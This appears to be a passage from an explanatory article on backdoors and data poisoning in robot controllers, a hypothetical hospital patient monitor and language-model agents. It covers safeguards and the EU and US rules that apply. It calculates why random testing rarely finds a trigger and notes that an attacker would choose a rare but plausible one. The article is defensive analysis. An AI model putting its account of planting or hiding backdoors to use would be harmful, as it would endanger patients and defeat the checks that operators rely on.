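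Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to adjust the arm's joints. A camera would show nothing unusual in the scene. A more direct precaution would be for a separate controller to return the arm to a verified position before each task.

The data-poisoning part of these attacks should also work against a Mamba-based controller. Forgetting might not prevent the attack, because smolVLA receives the instruction again each time it plans a group of movements. A controller that received the instruction only once and then processed a long stream of camera images would have to retain the trigger, which is harder.

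### What 300 hospital tests can show

Suppose a hospital tests Parmar's hypothetical monitor, which reads 4,320 one-minute readings (72 hours), on 300 randomly chosen patient records and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 1% of records like these.

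Suppose the model has a backdoor triggered by one particular sequence of ten readings, each with 20 possible values. There are 20^10, or about 10^13, such sequences, so if all are equally likely, a random ten-minute window has about a 1 in 10^13 chance of matching the trigger. Each record contains 4,311 overlapping windows, so 300 records contain about 1.3 million. The chance that the trigger appears anywhere in the test is therefore about 1 in 8 million. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the hospital would need about 7 billion records, equivalent to monitoring one patient for 58 million years.

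Real vital signs are far more predictable than this. A heart rate of 72 is likely to be followed by something close to 72. The table shows how the result changes if each reading in the trigger is more common:

| Chance that each reading matches | Chance that a ten-minute window matches | Chance that 300 records contain the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10^13 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 7,700 |
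| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 million | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 | Almost certain |

An attacker has good reason to avoid the last two rows, because a trigger that appears in testing would also appear in ordinary patients' data and expose the backdoor. The attacker's best choice is a sequence that is medically plausible but very rare.

Even if the trigger appeared, the test might not reveal the backdoor, because the planted answer, "stable", is correct for a patient who really is stable. If only one record in 20 includes a deterioration at the right time, the chance of exposing the backdoor in the first row falls to about one in 160 million. A long delay between the trigger and the response would also make it hard to connect the two.

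Increasing the number of tests to 30,000 would usefully lower the upper limit on the ordinary failure rate to 0.01%, but the chance of encountering the rarest trigger would still be only one in 79,000. Random testing estimates how often a model fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who knows the trigger and can supply it at any time.

### What each safeguard covers

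Since testing can't exclude a backdoor, the hospital has to control what goes into the model and limit what a wrong answer can do.

| Safeguard | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Poison from unknown or untrusted contributors | Poison from a trusted source |
| Signed weights | Changes after the publisher signed the file | A backdoor that was already there |
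| Code review | A hidden switch in the model's program | A backdoor in the weights |
| State reset | A trigger left over from another patient or session | A trigger in the current patient's data |
| Second model | A backdoor that only one model has | Poison that reached both models |
| Independent fallback | Harm from wrong answers, whatever the cause | Errors the fallback can't recognise |

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from and who changed it. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the record to find everything they supplied, remove it and retrain. The record doesn't show that an example is harmless. IBM describes a system that tracks metadata and licences for more than 2.7 petabytes of training data for its Granite models.

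Provenance works better when combined with simple checks of the content. Each poisoned recording in Bühler and Schutera's attack repeated one camera image for its full length while the target position stayed constant. A program could flag that pattern even if it wasn't designed to detect backdoors. An attacker could make more realistic recordings, but that would take more work than altering existing ones, which takes almost none.

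IBM also signs its Granite models cryptographically, so users can check that nobody has changed the files since they were signed. But the signature can't show whether IBM trained on poisoned data. It also stops applying once someone fine-tunes or compresses the model, so whoever does that has to sign the new version and document what they did. A customer who outsources fine-tuning could ask for only the added LoRA weights and combine them with a verified copy of the original model. This keeps the vendor from altering the original weights, although the added ones could still contain a backdoor.

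A code review covers only the version reviewed. The hospital should keep using that exact version, because the code in the repository can change after the review.

### Clearing the state between patients

A hospital could run a 72-hour monitor in two ways. Each minute, the monitor could reset its hidden state and reread the whole window, which takes about 6.2 million updates per patient per day. Or it could keep the state and add only the newest reading, which takes 1,440. This saving is one of the attractions of a state space model, but keeping the state also means that a trigger can remain in it after the trigger's readings are more than 72 hours old.

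If the system keeps a state for each bed instead of each patient, a trigger from one patient could also affect the next. Parmar describes a similar danger in a security centre where several analysts share a running model. An attacker submits crafted log entries in one session, and the altered state then suppresses alerts in another. This attack would work without a backdoor if the system failed to separate its users.

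Parmar proposes keeping a separate state for each user and session, resetting it at every session boundary and after at most 30 minutes of inactivity, and logging all resets. In a hospital, the state should be reset when the patient changes. An idle limit makes less sense there, because a sensor that comes loose for half an hour could cause the loss of three days of history. The reset must also clear the buffer of recent tokens used by the short convolution and, in a hybrid model, the attention cache. If the monitor re-reads a window of past readings, the hospital must also remove the previous patient's readings from it.

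To test the separation, Parmar suggests making 1,000 deliberate attempts to influence one session from another and requiring that none succeed. By the same calculation as before, passing this test would only show that similar attempts succeed at most about 0.3% of the time. An engineer can do better by comparing the stored values with their starting values after each reset, because a correct reset leaves no difference. Parmar also proposes approving a model if it scores at least 85% on every item of a checklist that includes session isolation. That threshold is hard to justify when resets can be checked this way and a monitor that separates only 85% of patients isn't safe.

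Resetting more often would remove a stored trigger sooner, but the monitor would also lose its record of what is normal for the patient. Running two copies that reset at different times could get around this. If only one copy had reset since the trigger arrived, the other would still hold it, and their predictions might differ. This is untested, and it would fail if the attacker could repeat the trigger.

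### A second model and a fallback

Comparing two models is useful only if they are unlikely to share a backdoor. A transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same poisoned records could learn the same trigger, as Wu and Zhang's attack on four image models suggests. Different training data and a different supplier therefore matter more than a different architecture, although a different architecture still helps against backdoors in one model's code or in the way it handles its state.

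The hospital must also decide what to do when the models disagree. With 30 beds and a prediction every minute, each model makes 43,200 predictions a day. If each is wrong 1% of the time, but never at the same time, they disagree about 860 times a day. Errors would often come in runs, which would reduce the number of separate incidents, but staff still couldn't investigate every mismatch. The hospital could instead act on whichever prediction is more serious. An attacker who wanted to hide a deterioration would then have to fool both models, but could still cause false alarms by compromising only one.

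The fallback shouldn't depend on either model. A conventional alarm that sounds when oxygen saturation falls below a fixed limit can run alongside the monitor, as long as the monitor can't silence it. The alarm protects against any cause of monitor failure, including unforeseen backdoors. It can't fully replace the monitor, which is meant to warn staff hours before a fixed limit would, so an attacker could still take away that early warning.

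In robots, a separate controller can limit speed and force, but stopping isn't always safe. The arm in Bühler and Schutera's experiment did no harm when it froze holding a Lego brick, but a robot that froze while holding something heavy above a person might.

For language-model agents, the equivalent safeguard is to enforce permissions outside the model. Le Mercier and colleagues warn that an agent that loses earlier text could lose access restrictions or confidentiality instructions with it. The surrounding software can block a forbidden action whether the model has lost the rule or has a backdoor that overrides it.

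### European law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data ("data poisoning") or pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). They may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article applies to the complete system, so a company that builds a patient monitor on a downloaded model can't rely on the model's publisher to meet these requirements.

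These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

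The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Machinery, which would include many industrial robots, is now handled separately. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these should also apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users or improves performance doesn't automatically count as one if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A monitor that could report a critical patient as stable is unlikely to meet that condition. If adopted, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules for medical devices and change the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies to them.

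Article 15 does not specify a number of tests or an acceptable attack success rate. White & Case note that many of the technical standards are still in development. The article names poisoned data and poisoned components, but a switch in the model's code or a state shared between patients would have to come under its general duty to resist attacks that exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

### American guidance

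The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what manufacturers should submit, but it is not binding. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, said in October 2026 that the guidance was still a draft, but it advises manufacturers to address data poisoning in their submissions.

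Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some of these questions concern products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. These make sense for backdoors, because the attack can take place during training, before the device reaches a hospital, and the trigger can arrive through an ordinary sensor. The law firm, which advises manufacturers, also points to CR515:2025, an FDA-recognised report on the security of machine learning in medical devices.

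Attackers can also introduce a backdoor through a model update. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes an optional procedure in which a manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance on certain future changes. A plan could allow retraining on new hospital data. If it required only that the new version perform as well as the old one on clean test records, a backdoored update could pass. The plan should therefore also set rules for where the new data comes from and who may alter it.

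NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary and creates no duty to test or certify a model. It helps specify which attacks a safeguard must cover, but its terms don't exactly match those of the AI Act. NIST uses "model poisoning" for direct changes to a model that give it malicious behaviour, while the Act applies the term to manipulated pre-trained components, which could include a model trained on poisoned data. A hospital that asks a supplier for protection against model poisoning should state in the contract whether this covers the weights, the code, the training data or all three.
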